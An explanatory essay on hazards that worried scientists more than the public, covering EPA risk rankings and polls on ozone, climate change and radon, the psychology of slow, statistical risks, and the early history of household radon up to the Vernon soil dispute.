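# Hazards that alarmed scientists more than the public

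## What it means for scientists to be more alarmed than the public

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and its risk is how likely and how severe the harm is. Specialists often judge a hazard's risk differently from the public, and psychologists, pollsters and regulators have been measuring the difference since the 1970s. For most of that time they focused on cases where the public feared something, usually nuclear power or a toxic chemical, that specialists thought fairly safe. But ozone depletion, climate change and household radon (a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into buildings and can cause lung cancer) worried specialists when most people gave them less thought. A difference in that direction is a reversed gap.

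### Nuclear power and the familiar pattern

The standard illustration comes from surveys that the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in the United States in the late 1970s. They asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while a panel of professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth.

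Ignorance of the death toll explains only part of this gap. In *Risk Perceptions* (1997), a review of the research, Bostrom concludes that laypeople can roughly rank hazards by yearly deaths, but that their sense of risk also depends on other qualities, such as whether a hazard could kill many people at once and whether anyone can control it. When researchers had people rate hazards on a long list of such qualities, the ratings fell into two groups. The dread factor covers how catastrophic and uncontrollable a hazard seems, and the unknown factor covers how unfamiliar it is and how hard its harm is to observe. Together they are the best predictors of how risky laypeople consider a hazard, and nuclear power scores high on both.

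Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, uses "outrage" for the features other than expected harm, such as blame, coercion and unfairness, that make people upset about a hazard. In the formula Bostrom describes, perceived risk is expected harm plus outrage. Nuclear power has low expected harm but provokes high outrage, so the public worries about it more than specialists do. By the same formula, a hazard that kills many people but gives them nobody to be angry with should leave the public calm while specialists worry.

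### The EPA's 31 problems

The first systematic evidence of reversed gaps came from an effort by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find out whether it was working on the largest problems. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 EPA career managers and experts spent some nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. They formed four work groups, one for each type of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as haze and corroded materials. Each group ranked the problems separately, and nobody combined the four rankings. The groups counted only the risk that remained after existing pollution controls.

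The groups had less evidence than they had hoped. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the office that published the result, describes it in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* as expert opinion more than quantitative analysis. The cancer group, for example, tied radon for first place with workers' exposure to chemicals. It had an estimate of 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year for radon and about 250 cancers a year for workers. The second estimate covered four of the more than 20,000 substances that workers might encounter, and the group moved the problem to the top by consensus. It ranked ozone depletion seventh, but said the problem would rank higher if its projection of an additional 10,000 skin-cancer deaths a year by 2100 proved right. It did not assess global warming because it did not think cancer was a significant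 part of the problem.

The other groups ranked the problems differently. According to Morgenstern, ozone depletion was among the few problems that ranked high on three of the four lists or at least medium on all of them. Radon ranked high on the two health lists and low on the ecological and welfare lists, while global warming ranked the other way around. So even within one agency in one year, whether experts were alarmed about global warming depended on which kind of harm they were considering.

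The study then compared its rankings with national polls on environmental problems by the Roper Organization, a survey firm. The public was most concerned about chemical waste disposal, water pollution, chemical plant accidents and air pollution. Indoor air pollution, which included radon, and global warming were in the lowest group. Morgenstern's summary of the polls leaves out the ozone layer, but Roper asked about it early in 1988. Its destruction was a "very serious" problem to 47 percent of Americans, and 33 percent said the same of the greenhouse effect.

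EPA spending had followed public worry. Morgenstern lists radon, other indoor air pollution, ozone depletion and global warming among the areas of high risk and low EPA effort. He lists active hazardous waste sites and abandoned ones, which the Superfund programme cleans up, among the areas of high effort and medium or low risk. Voters took their worries to Congress, Congress wrote them into statutes with deadlines, and the agency used its staff and money to meet the deadlines.

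Morgenstern does not think the mismatch was necessarily wrong. Some problems, such as industrial discharge into rivers, looked small in 1987 because the agency had spent years controlling them, and the risk would have returned if the spending had stopped. He finds this defence weaker for waste sites, where risks looked low even without much past effort. He thought the first dollars spent on a neglected area do the most good, though he admits that his office had not done the analysis to show it.

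The exercise's most quoted result, that experts and the public ranked the problems in almost opposite orders, calls for caution for two reasons. First, the EPA staff deliberately ignored whether a risk was voluntary, familiar, fairly distributed or easy to control. Similar qualities drive lay judgment, so the comparison was likely to show a difference. Second, abandoned hazardous waste sites, the supposed example of misplaced public fear, ranked eighth on the cancer list, directly below ozone depletion. That ranking rested on an estimate of just over 1,000 cancers a year, which the group had extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000.

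### The 1990 review

William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board to check the agency's risk rankings. The Board formed a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers from universities, state governments, companies and public interest groups. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the committee praised the agency's courage in attempting the comparison but criticised the rankings. Most of the 31 problems were so broad that the ranking "cannot be evaluated with rigor or confidence". The agency had drawn the categories to match its own statutes and offices, so the list compared pollutants (drinking water contaminants) with sources (mining waste) and with the people exposed (workers). It left out habitat and species loss because no EPA programme dealt with them. Data on how many people were exposed to each pollutant, and how toxic it was, often did not exist. Morgenstern's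 colleagues had been satisfied after nine months of work that their relative rankings were sound, but the Board's health specialists doubted that anyone could yet rank health risks accurately.

The Board therefore declined to produce a new ranking and instead sorted problems into groups. Its ecologists named four as relatively high-risk: habitat destruction, loss of species, ozone depletion and global climate change. They expected these to stay high-risk even with better data, because the areas affected were so large and recovery would take so long. Its health specialists named outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution including radon, and contaminated drinking water.

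An American poll shows where the public stood in March 1990. *Comparing perceptions of risk*, a textbook box, prints its results beside the Board's list. The figures for ozone, climate and oil spills match those that two Roper executives gave in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), which also includes the 1988 figures.

| Problem | The Board's view, 1990 | "Very serious", 1988 (%) | "Very serious", 1990 (%) |
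|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | High risk to ecosystems | 47 | 60 |
| Climate change | High risk to ecosystems | 33 | 48 |
| Indoor air pollution | High risk to health | no figure | 22 |
| Radon | High risk to health | no figure | 17 |
| Oil spills | Low risk to ecosystems | 38 | 60 |
| Hazardous waste sites | On neither high-risk list | no figure | 66 |

The gap between scientists' and the public's concern about ozone had nearly closed. At 60 percent, public concern about the ozone layer matched concern about nuclear accidents, and only a few problems, including hazardous waste, ranked higher. Results were similar in a British poll of May 1989, with 56 percent "very worried" about ozone and 44 percent about climate. Concern about radon was small and, according to the Roper executives, declining. Concern about climate change fell between that for ozone and radon. Public opinion on climate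 was moving quickly towards the scientists' view, some years before American opinion on it split by party.

Not all of this shift can be read as the public learning from scientists. Between 1988 and 1990, the share answering "very serious" rose for 18 of Roper's 29 problems. The largest rise in the table, 22 points, was for oil spills, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. That rise moved the public further from the Board, which considered oil spills a low risk because ecosystems usually recover from them. A general increase in environmental worry therefore narrowed some gaps where scientists had been more alarmed than the public, but widened one where the public had been more alarmed.

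### What a gap can consist of

"Scientists are more worried than the public" can mean at least four things, and a survey that measures one may provide little evidence about the others.

People may differ over whether the hazard exists or what it does. Pollsters test for this by asking whether it is happening, what causes it, and whom it harms. In Roper's work on radon, respondents were as concerned about radon in people's homes for its effect on nature and wildlife as for its effect on human health. The EPA put radon at the top of its list because of lung cancer. Someone who calls radon a mild problem while thinking of it as a threat to wildlife as much as to people has not really weighed the same risk as the experts.

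The March 1990 Roper poll asked people to grade how serious each problem was. Polling firms use different scales, so their figures are hard to combine. In a 1989 Gallup poll, 51 percent of people said they worried "a great deal" about the ozone layer and 35 percent said so about global warming. Both figures are lower than the shares who answered "very serious" in the Roper poll a year later. Some of the difference may be a real change over the year, and some may come from the wording of the questions.

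Priority is how an issue ranks against others, while salience is how readily it comes to mind unprompted. Pollsters measure salience by asking an open question about the country's most important problems. People can consider an issue serious without naming it. In polls from 1976 and 1977, discussed in Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, few people volunteered the environment as a top problem, yet concern was strong when interviewers asked about it directly. Pollsters measure priority by making people choose. In April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53 percent of Americans picked reducing pollution from Gallup's list of national problems, three points behind reducing crime. In a much later Gallup survey, 67 percent preferred protecting the environment to economic growth, but environmental protection ranked only eighth in a list of twelve issues.

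People also rank hazards differently because they want to protect different things. When Roper asked Americans in August 1990 for the major reason to protect the environment, nearly three-quarters said people's health and about a fifth said natural places and things. The Board had placed climate change and ozone depletion among its risks to ecosystems, and was urging the EPA to give ecosystems the same weight as health. Someone who accepted every fact in the Board's report but cared most about health could still rank climate change lower.

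The last of the four is willingness to act, as shown by payments, sacrifices, votes, or test kits bought and used. Researchers who cannot observe these ask people what they would give up. Hammitt's *Comparative Risk Analysis* (1997) cites a study of blood transfusions in which members of the public would pay more to reduce the risk of HIV than of hepatitis, even when hepatitis infection was 75 times as likely. Government budgets also measure action, and the budget comparison gave the EPA's study its political force. LSU Law, introducing the report to students, describes it as a later "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections.

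### How surveys create or hide a gap

The wording of a poll question can change answers more than two years of news. In 1990 Roper asked one national sample about "solid waste created by people's litter and trash", and 51 percent called it very serious. It asked a second national sample about "non-hazardous waste sites such as trash from households and industry", and 31 percent did. The 20-point difference is larger than the rise in concern over either ozone or climate between 1988 and 1990. The Roper executives draw the same lesson about the two leading problems in their own table, which both had the word "hazardous" in their names. Trends can still be reliable if the pollster keeps the wording fixed, but the gap between two problems in a single poll is much less reliable.

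The choice of experts matters as much. An expert on a hazard is someone who works on it, and few of the people in these studies worked on more than a handful of the problems they judged. The EPA picked its cancer group from its own managers and technical staff, largely for their familiarity with cancer risk assessment. The Board's committee included people from General Motors, Union Carbide and the Environmental Defense Fund. Scientists' judgments vary with their field and employer. Bostrom cites work by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, who found that life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and that university scientists saw more risk in them than scientists who worked as business consultants. Anyone comparing AI specialists with the public must also choose which specialists to count as experts.

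Hammitt's own survey shows how much people grouped together as experts can disagree. At a 1996 conference, he asked 56 risk professionals and students to sort 24 risks into high, medium and low importance, with eight in each class. Half rated global warming high and 17 percent rated it low. For hazardous waste, 31 percent chose high, 45 percent medium and 24 percent low. Averaging those answers would produce a single expert view that most of the respondents did not hold.

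In the same survey, surface-water pollution came near the top, with 64 percent rating it high. Hammitt had expected a lower rating because, by his account, the EPA had rated all its categories of surface-water pollution low or medium. He suspects the result was higher because the survey combined them into one item. His summary somewhat oversimplifies the EPA's result, since Morgenstern reports surface-water pollution as high on the ecological and welfare lists, but his point about combining hazards still holds. Whoever draws up the list decides whether radon is its own item or part of "indoor air", and that choice affects how the hazard ranks.

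Ranks also lose information. The EPA's cancer group gave the same rank to a problem with thousands of estimated cases and one with 250, and several members worried that a numbered list would suggest an accuracy they did not have. Absolute scores, on the other hand, can make every problem look alike. Majorities of Roper's respondents considered 28 of the 29 problems at least "somewhat serious", so counting that answer as concern would have revealed very few gaps. Experts and the public also answered different questions in both 1987 and 1990. The EPA compared its staff's ordering of risks with the percentage of citizens who chose a particular phrase. That comparison is good enough to show that experts and the public differed widely on radon, but not whether the public's 48 percent on climate change was lower than the experts' concern, or by how much.

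Another choice is whether to measure the risk to a population or to a person. The cancer group ranked problems mainly by the expected number of cases in the whole country. It noted that individual risks from waste sites could be very high, though it could not estimate how many people faced them. A family living beside an abandoned dump may be right that it is the worst environmental problem they face, but their view would count as mistaken in a ranking by national totals.

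### Whether the public's judgment is an error

The Board did not treat the public's list as just a worse version of its own. It wanted the EPA to teach people more about risk, since scientists have information that the public lacks. But it also held that public perceptions reflect values such as justice and equity, which a government has a duty to protect, and that scientific understanding should not determine policy alone. In a passage reprinted in EPA Journal, the Board left open whether better education would change people's minds or they were already reacting rationally to some quality of the risk that the experts had failed to consider. Bostrom objects to the contrast between "perceived" and "real" risk because it presumes which side should change its view. She points out that even a formal definition of risk involves a choice, since experts who look at the worst possible outcome will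 disagree with experts who look at the average loss.

Hammitt's results suggest that scientists and the public disagree partly because they value different things. The professionals in his study ranked car accidents far above airline accidents, and pesticide exposure among farmworkers above pesticide residues on food, roughly in line with the deaths and illnesses each causes. They seem to have given little weight to dread or to whether a person chose the risk. That is one defensible way to rank hazards, but people who give those qualities more weight are not making a factual mistake.

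The defence works best for hazardous waste, where a company has imposed a danger on its neighbours, and much less well for radon, where the polls show confusion about what the gas does. It is also hard to find a value that would explain why the word "non-hazardous" lowers concern about household rubbish by 20 points.

The argument also applies to scientists when they are the more alarmed group, though its defenders seldom mention this. Much of the Board's alarm about climate change and ozone came from its own judgment about time and scale. It argued that society should treat some long-lasting, widespread risks as high even where the data are incomplete, and should pay to reduce them as one pays an insurance premium, because waiting could cost more than acting unnecessarily. Chemistry and ecology can show how long the damage would last, but the Board's 39 members had no special authority on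 how much a present generation should pay to spare a later one. A member of the public could disagree with them about that without getting any of the science wrong.

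## Why slow, statistical hazards cause little alarm

Differences in values help explain why an ecologist and a member of the public rank climate change differently, but not why many people who accept that a hazard is serious still do not worry about it. Psychologists have several explanations, most of which start from the idea that worry moves people to protect themselves more than calculation does. On this view, some hazards cause little worry because of how people learn about them.

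### What people learn from their own lives

People learn about a risk from experience or from a description, such as a forecast or a table of odds. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether both ways of learning lead to the same choices in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They offered 100 students in Haifa simple gambles for small sums. Half read the possible outcomes and their odds. The others pressed two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what came up, then chose one to play for money.

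The problem closest to buying insurance offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Among students who had read the odds, 64 percent accepted the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of students who pressed buttons. Across all six problems, the share choosing the option with the better average outcome differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points.

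The students who pressed buttons did so a median of 15 times per problem, and 78 percent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the insurance problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent presses also influenced the students' choices more than early ones.

The same arithmetic applies to hazards outside the laboratory. Suppose a flood has a 1 percent chance of striking a town each year. Someone who lives there for 30 years has about a 74 percent chance (0.99^30) of never seeing one. Judging by experience alone, about three in four residents would conclude that the town does not flood. Most of the rest will have seen one flood in 30 years, which suggests a yearly risk more than three times the true one. If the yearly chance doubles to 2 percent, about 55 percent of 30-year residents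 will still never see a flood. A researcher with 30 years of records from 100 such towns, each flooding independently, would expect about 30 floods at the old rate and 60 at the new one, and would probably notice the change.

Telling residents the yearly odds only partly solves the problem. Bostrom cites evidence that people underestimate how much risk accumulates over repeated small exposures, so someone who hears "1 percent a year" will probably guess that the 30-year risk is below the true 26 percent.

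*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) used these findings to explain why climate scientists were more worried than the public. In many regions, personal experience is not enough to alarm even farmers and fishers, whose income depends on the weather. Climate scientists have better data and are trained to trust statistics, and some have seen the changes first-hand in the Arctic or on Pacific islands.

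The same mechanism can also make the public more worried than experts. Weber's example is the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. A parent reads that figure and worries, while a doctor remembers thousands of uneventful injections. Hertwig and Wulff calculate in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* that if the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes seizures in two children per 10,000, a doctor would have to give about 23,000 injections to be 99 percent sure of seeing a seizure. Experts who rely on personal memory can therefore overlook rare harms as easily as anyone else.

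How much of this is psychology is disputed. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the difference was sampling error, because people who draw small samples tend to miss rare events and so the two groups had seen different odds, as Barron and Ursino (2013) describe in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, largely supports them. The average difference was 9.7 or 13.4 points, depending on the measure, and about 20 points when one option was a sure thing. Small samples were the largest cause, although some difference remained when sampling error was almost absent.

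For real hazards, the objection does little to weaken Weber's account, because the people whose calm needs explaining are those who have never seen a flood because floods are rare. It does affect the remedy, since better records should help people whose only problem is too little experience.

A more serious difficulty is that most people learn about climate change from descriptions, and in the laboratory people give too much weight to rare events that are described to them. Newspaper readers would therefore be expected to be too alarmed. Weber suggested that people exaggerate a small described risk if the hazard has qualities such as dread, and otherwise ignore it, but she offered this as a hypothesis for others to test.

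Hertwig and Wulff add that when people have both warnings and their own experience to go on, experience often has more influence. People give a warning less weight if it comes after a run of safe experiences than if it comes at the start. Nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite volcanologists' warnings and cash bonuses for moving away. Most of them have never seen it erupt, since the last eruption was in 1944. They may also stay for their jobs, families and houses, so the example is suggestive at best.

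### A trend hidden in the weather

Unlike a rare flood, gradual warming happens all the time in amounts too small to feel. To use round numbers for illustration, a town might warm by 0.2°C per decade, while its average temperature in any one year typically differs from the trend by 0.8°C. The trend adds 0.02°C from one year to the next, so the chance that next year will be warmer than this one is about 51 percent. After 30 years the trend has added 0.6°C, still less than the ordinary yearly variation. A resident who compared one year with another 30 years earlier would find the later year cooler about three times in ten.

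Written records reveal slow trends better than memory does. When a statistician fits a straight line to *n* yearly averages, the uncertainty of its slope (the standard error) is σ√(12/(*n*³ − *n*)), where σ is the typical yearly variation. By a common rule of thumb, a trend is detectable once it is twice its standard error. With σ at 0.8°C, detecting the town's trend takes 43 years of thermometer records.

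If scientists average the records of 64 such towns, far enough apart that their temperatures vary independently from year to year, the trend stays the same but the yearly variation falls by a factor of 8, the square root of 64, to 0.1°C. Eleven years of records are then enough to detect the warming. Real detection takes longer, because warm years come in runs and neighbouring towns share them. But the example shows how scientists with a network of stations can detect warming three decades earlier than they could from the best-kept record in a single town, and even longer before a resident who keeps no record could.

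Weber and Stern concluded in *Public Understanding of Climate Change in the United States* (2011) that in most American places it was "virtually impossible" to detect climate change from personal experience. Changes in extreme weather are no easier to notice, because it takes a long time to tell whether a once-in-50-years event has become more frequent.

The amount of warming matters less than its ratio to local variation, which Climate Lab Book's *From the familiar to the unknown* calls signal-to-noise. The largest warming has been in the north, outside the tropics. But Hawkins, Frame and colleagues (2020), in *Observed emergence of the climate change signal*, found that the largest temperature changes relative to natural variability were in tropical regions.

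If people stay calm because the signal of climate change is hard to see, they should be more concerned where it is clearer. Weber and Stern cite surveys from Alaska and Florida, where the signal was relatively strong. People in those surveys who had personally been exposed to the effects of climate change were much more concerned and willing to act. This fits the explanation, though people who already worry about the climate may also be quicker to notice such effects.

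People judge global warming by the weather even when the weather is very weak evidence. *Waiting for a Signal* (Immerwahr, 1999), a report based on polls and five focus groups, quotes a woman in Phoenix who doubted global warming because the city had just had its coolest June in a long time. Others took hot spells as proof of warming.

Recent experiments suggest that the form of the data matters too. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes a study in which people saw a town's climate record either as temperatures or as a list of the winters when its lake froze. The two records had equally strong trends, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was a moderate 0.4 standard deviations among 799 participants, according to the abstract in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Perceived impact of climate change by NOMIS researchers* (2025).

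People who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had risen more, although the record showed no temperatures. A yes-or-no record may therefore make people less complacent partly by giving them a false impression of the change.

### Distant harm and unnamed victims

Much of the harm from climate change will come decades from now, but the cost of preventing it comes now. Economists usually account for delay by discounting, or shrinking a future cost by a fixed percentage for each year until it occurs. At 3 percent a year, a loss of $100 in 50 years counts as about $23 today, and at 5 percent as about $9. Someone who uses the higher rate could accept everything scientists predict for 2075 and still want to spend very little to prevent it.

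People's actual choices are less consistent than this. They discount steeply between today and next year, but much less between five and six years from now. Weber describes this pattern, known as hyperbolic discounting, as mostly a restatement of the problem and looks for its causes. One possible cause is that people imagine distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. They may think of coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years only as a general idea, but picture a particular street and house when a hurricane is due tomorrow. People react more emotionally to concrete things, so they feel the immediate sacrifice more than the distant benefit.

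Weber and Eric Johnson offer another explanation. They argue that people choosing between having something now and waiting for it think first of reasons to have it now, which makes it harder to think of reasons to wait. When Weber and her colleagues prompted people to list the reasons for waiting before the reasons for having it now, people discounted delayed outcomes far less. Weber left to future research whether the same reordering would make anyone feel more at risk.

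Victims of slow hazards are also hard to identify. Scientists may estimate how many lung cancers radon causes in a year, but they can rarely say which patients would have stayed healthy without it. In 2003 Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tested whether people give more to victims who have already been determined. In a laboratory game, some participants lost their money, and others could give up some of their own to help them. People gave more when the losers had already been drawn than when the draw was still to come, though they learned nothing about the losers either way. In a field experiment, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already picked the family that would benefit.

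A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help one identified person more readily than anonymous victims, is weak on average. More recently, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic and found no difference between appeals for one named child and appeals based on statistics. These experiments also measure generosity, and someone may give little to unnamed victims while still thinking that the hazard is serious. The anonymity of victims is therefore a weaker explanation for the lack of alarm than its popularity suggests.

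### Limits on worry and attention

Another explanation is that people can only worry so much, so worrying more about one thing makes them worry less about others. Weber calls this the finite pool of worry. Her main evidence is a study of Argentine farmers she did with James Hansen and Sabine Marx. The farmers planned a season's crops twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather, and rated their worries from 0 to 10 each time. After the forecast, their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each round, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

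Weber also suggests that American concern about the environment fell after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because concern about terrorism had risen. The farmers' ratings, however, may reflect only a brief shift in attention. Someone who has just read a bad forecast is thinking about rain, and may rate politics lower without having become less worried about it.

Polls do not fit the idea of a fixed pool of worry very well, because worries about different environmental problems tended to rise and fall together. Concern about most of Roper's environmental problems rose in the late 1980s. Between 1989 and 1997, according to Immerwahr's figures, the share who worried "a great deal" fell by at least ten points for all five environmental problems polled in both years. A fixed pool could still exist if worry about the environment as a whole competes with worry about crime or the economy, but that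 is hard to test with ordinary polls.

COVID-19 was a better test, because a large new worry reached nearly everyone at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed people in Britain in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little or no fall in concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that people who worried more about the pandemic did not worry less about the climate. Attention to climate change did fall, so the limited pool seems to be one of attention, which is closer to salience than to seriousness. The fall in attention still matters for policy, since governments tend to respond to what people are talking about.

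Weber found that farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s usually changed how they farmed, protected their prices, or lobbied the government, but rarely did more than one of these. She calls this single-action bias, and argues that the first step relieves the worry that prompted it. Some of the evidence has a simpler explanation. Argentine farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, but farmers with stored grain may need insurance less.

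### No villain and no sudden start

In a 2006 newspaper essay, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that the human brain responds best to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and sudden, and that climate change is none of these. Soon afterwards, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared American reactions to climate change and terrorism. He argued that Americans were willing to pay for protection from terrorism because it had a vivid recent example and people to be outraged at, both of which climate change lacked. He also thought that Americans were roughly weighing costs and benefits, and that they expected climate policy to bring them little benefit soon.

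Weber gives a similar evolutionary explanation, in which fear responds quickly to the kinds of danger our ancestors faced but fails to respond to complex, delayed ones. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and polls on ozone depletion count against it. The depletion was invisible, gradual and unintended, yet Americans had come to worry about it by 1990.

The focus groups in Immerwahr's report also complicate the idea that climate change has no villain. Participants readily blamed human greed, including that of people like themselves. A man in Charleston said that the way to solve global warming was to take away "people's motivation to live their current lifestyles". Blaming greed convinced participants that nothing would change, rather than making them outraged.

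### Averages and individuals

Many of these explanations draw on the research that identified the dread and unknown factors. In 2000, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the success of this research was partly an illusion. Researchers had averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before finding that the factors explained most of the variation in perceived risk. When Sjöberg looked at individuals' ratings, the factors explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation.

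A made-up example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard reflects a quality that everyone perceives alike, plus personal quirks with twice the standard deviation. The shared quality then explains 20 percent of the variance in one person's ratings. Averaging the ratings of 100 people cancels most of the quirks, so the shared quality explains 96 percent of the variance in the averages.

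Defenders of the tradition reply that averages suit their purpose, which was to explain why people in general find one hazard riskier than another. Michael Siegrist and colleagues later analysed the ratings without averaging across people and found similar factors, along with differences in how individuals used them.

The reply is mostly good enough for the gap between experts and the public, because that gap is a difference between averages. But it limits what the explanations can show. They may account for why people worry less about radon than about hazardous waste, but they do little to explain why one householder worries about radon and a neighbour does not.

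Habits of mind common to all humans also cannot explain large differences between countries. In the Gallup polls of 2007 and 2008 that Weber and Stern cite, 49 percent of Americans and 48 percent of Britons agreed that people were causing climate change, compared with 91 percent of Japanese and 81 percent of Argentines, though the question was about causes, not worry. Weber and Stern partly blame an organised campaign against the scientific consensus in the United States.

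### Whether calm is a mistake

Immerwahr's report suggests that many people had thought about global warming and decided, reasonably or not, that worrying was pointless. "Bias" may therefore be the wrong word, since it implies that they would have worried more if they had thought clearly. In a 1997 poll, 74 percent of Americans believed that the atmosphere was warming and that the long-run consequences could be catastrophic. Yet people in the focus groups could not name anything they could do that would make a difference. They thought any solution would need everyone, including other countries, to act at once, and they did not expect that to happen. Immerwahr concluded that they were frustrated rather than apathetic, and warned that more talk about how serious the problem was might only make them feel more hopeless.

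Individuals have a good economic reason not to act. Someone who gives up driving bears the whole burden but receives a tiny share of the benefit, so doing nothing can be sensible even for a person who fully accepts the science. It can also be sensible not to study the subject closely, since one better-informed voter will rarely change a policy.

But this argument is a better excuse for inaction than for low concern. People can say that a problem is serious without doing anything about it, and many did. The argument does not explain why, in the same 1997 poll data, only 24 percent worried about global warming "a great deal", or why people made the errors that Immerwahr found. A third of the public, for example, believed that nuclear power plants cause global warming. Forty-four percent thought scientists were divided on whether warming was a serious threat, and 42 percent thought most scientists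 believed it was. People who have heard that experts disagree may be reasoning well from poor information.

Hardly anyone can do much about climate change alone, so it is hard to tell whether a lack of alarm about it reflects bias or sensible resignation. Household radon is a better test for bias. It is just as slow and invisible, but homeowners can measure it with a cheap kit and reduce it without waiting for anyone else.

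## Radon: a hazard with no one to blame

In December 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, began setting off the alarms that checked workers for radioactive contamination. The plant had not yet generated power, and he set them off on his way in. Investigators traced the contamination to his house near Boyertown, where the air contained about 2,700 picocuries of radon per litre. (At one picocurie per litre, 37 atoms decay every second in each cubic metre of air.) The EPA later advised homeowners to act at 4 picocuries per litre, its "action level".

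Radon enters houses from the ground beneath them. Uranium in rock and soil decays to radium and then to radon, a gas with no colour or smell. A heated house has slightly lower air pressure than the soil, so it draws the gas in through cracks in the foundations, pipe openings and sump pumps. Radon then decays into radioactive solids that cling to dust and lodge in the lungs, where their radiation can cause cancer. Levels differ widely even between neighbouring homes, according to the University of Maryland School of Medicine's *Radon in Maryland*, so the only way to know a home's level is to test it.

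### From mines to living rooms

Doctors can rarely tell which lung cancers radon caused, so its death toll has to be estimated. The estimate starts with underground miners, who breathed far more radon than people do at home and whose lung cancer deaths rose with their exposure. The EPA assumes that risk falls in proportion to exposure, with no safe level, and applies the miners' risk to the radon levels in American homes. Its current estimate, from 2003, is about 21,000 deaths a year, with a range of 8,000 to 45,000. About 2,900 of the 21,000 are people who never smoked. The estimate behind radon's high rank in 1987 was lower.

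This extrapolation is open to doubt because most of the miners smoked and also breathed rock dust and diesel fumes. In *Element of Risk* (1993), the political scientist Leonard Cole argued that the EPA had alarmed the country on weak evidence, especially about non-smokers. *An Evaluation Of Strategies For Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation* (Doyle, McClelland and colleagues, 1990) reports that some critics wanted no action at any level until epidemiologists had done more studies. The National Academy of Sciences sided with the EPA and called the risk in some homes "real and substantial", according to *Promoting Radon Testing, Disclosure, and Remediation* (2011).

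The sceptics' most striking evidence came from the physicist Bernard Cohen, who found in the 1990s that American counties with more radon had less lung cancer. But county averages cannot show whether the people who breathed the radon were the ones who fell ill. Jerome Puskin of the EPA later found the same pattern for other smoking-related cancers but not for cancers unrelated to smoking. The most likely explanation is that people in high-radon counties smoked less.

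Better evidence came in 2005, when two teams pooled studies that had measured radon in the homes of lung cancer patients and of similar people without the disease. Sarah Darby and colleagues combined 13 European studies, and Daniel Krewski and colleagues combined seven North American ones. For each extra 2.7 picocuries of radon per litre of air, the risk of lung cancer rose by 8 percent in Europe and 11 percent in North America, though the North American result was only just distinguishable from no effect. After Darby's team allowed for errors in measuring radon, the European figure was 16 percent. The proportional increase was similar for smokers and non-smokers.

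These studies refute the claim that household radon is harmless, but the critics still have a point about the size of the risk. If 2.7 picocuries per litre adds 16 percent to the risk of lung cancer, the American average of about 1.25 adds 7.4 percent, and radon contributes to about 7 percent of lung cancers (0.074/1.074). In the mid-1990s, when lung cancer killed about 157,000 Americans a year, radon would have contributed to about 11,000 of those deaths. This rough figure is within the EPA's range but about half its central estimate.

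The risk to an individual depends mostly on smoking. Darby's team estimated that a lifelong non-smoker's chance of lung cancer by age 75 is about 0.4 percent with no radon and 0.7 percent at 10.8 picocuries per litre. For a smoker, the chance rises from about 10 percent to 16 percent. A non-smoker who ignores a reading slightly above the action level is therefore taking a small risk, even though such risks add up to thousands of deaths across a country.

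### The dump at Vernon

After the Watras case, officials in neighbouring New Jersey worried that news of radon would cause panic. The state set up a telephone hotline and sent speakers to towns that asked for them, but it did not mail information to households in high-risk areas. Few residents panicked. Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz found in *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (1987) that the most common reaction was apathy.

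At the same time, the state was trying to get rid of soil from an old factory that had made luminous paint. Industrial waste in the soil gave off radon, the same gas that was seeping into people's basements. The state planned to mix the soil with ordinary dirt and dump it in an abandoned quarry near the rural town of Vernon. The journalist Cristine Russell reported in a 1988 article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation that about 3,000 people came to a public meeting and 10,000 to a rally. Opponents also protested outside the governor's mansion and trained in civil disobedience, and the residents blocked the plan.

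State experts thought the diluted soil posed an insignificant risk. They also estimated that perhaps one in three homes in northern New Jersey had enough natural radon to justify repairs. Caron Chess, who studied the dispute with Billie Jo Hance for the EPA, thought it extremely likely that most of the protesters had never tested their own homes for radon.

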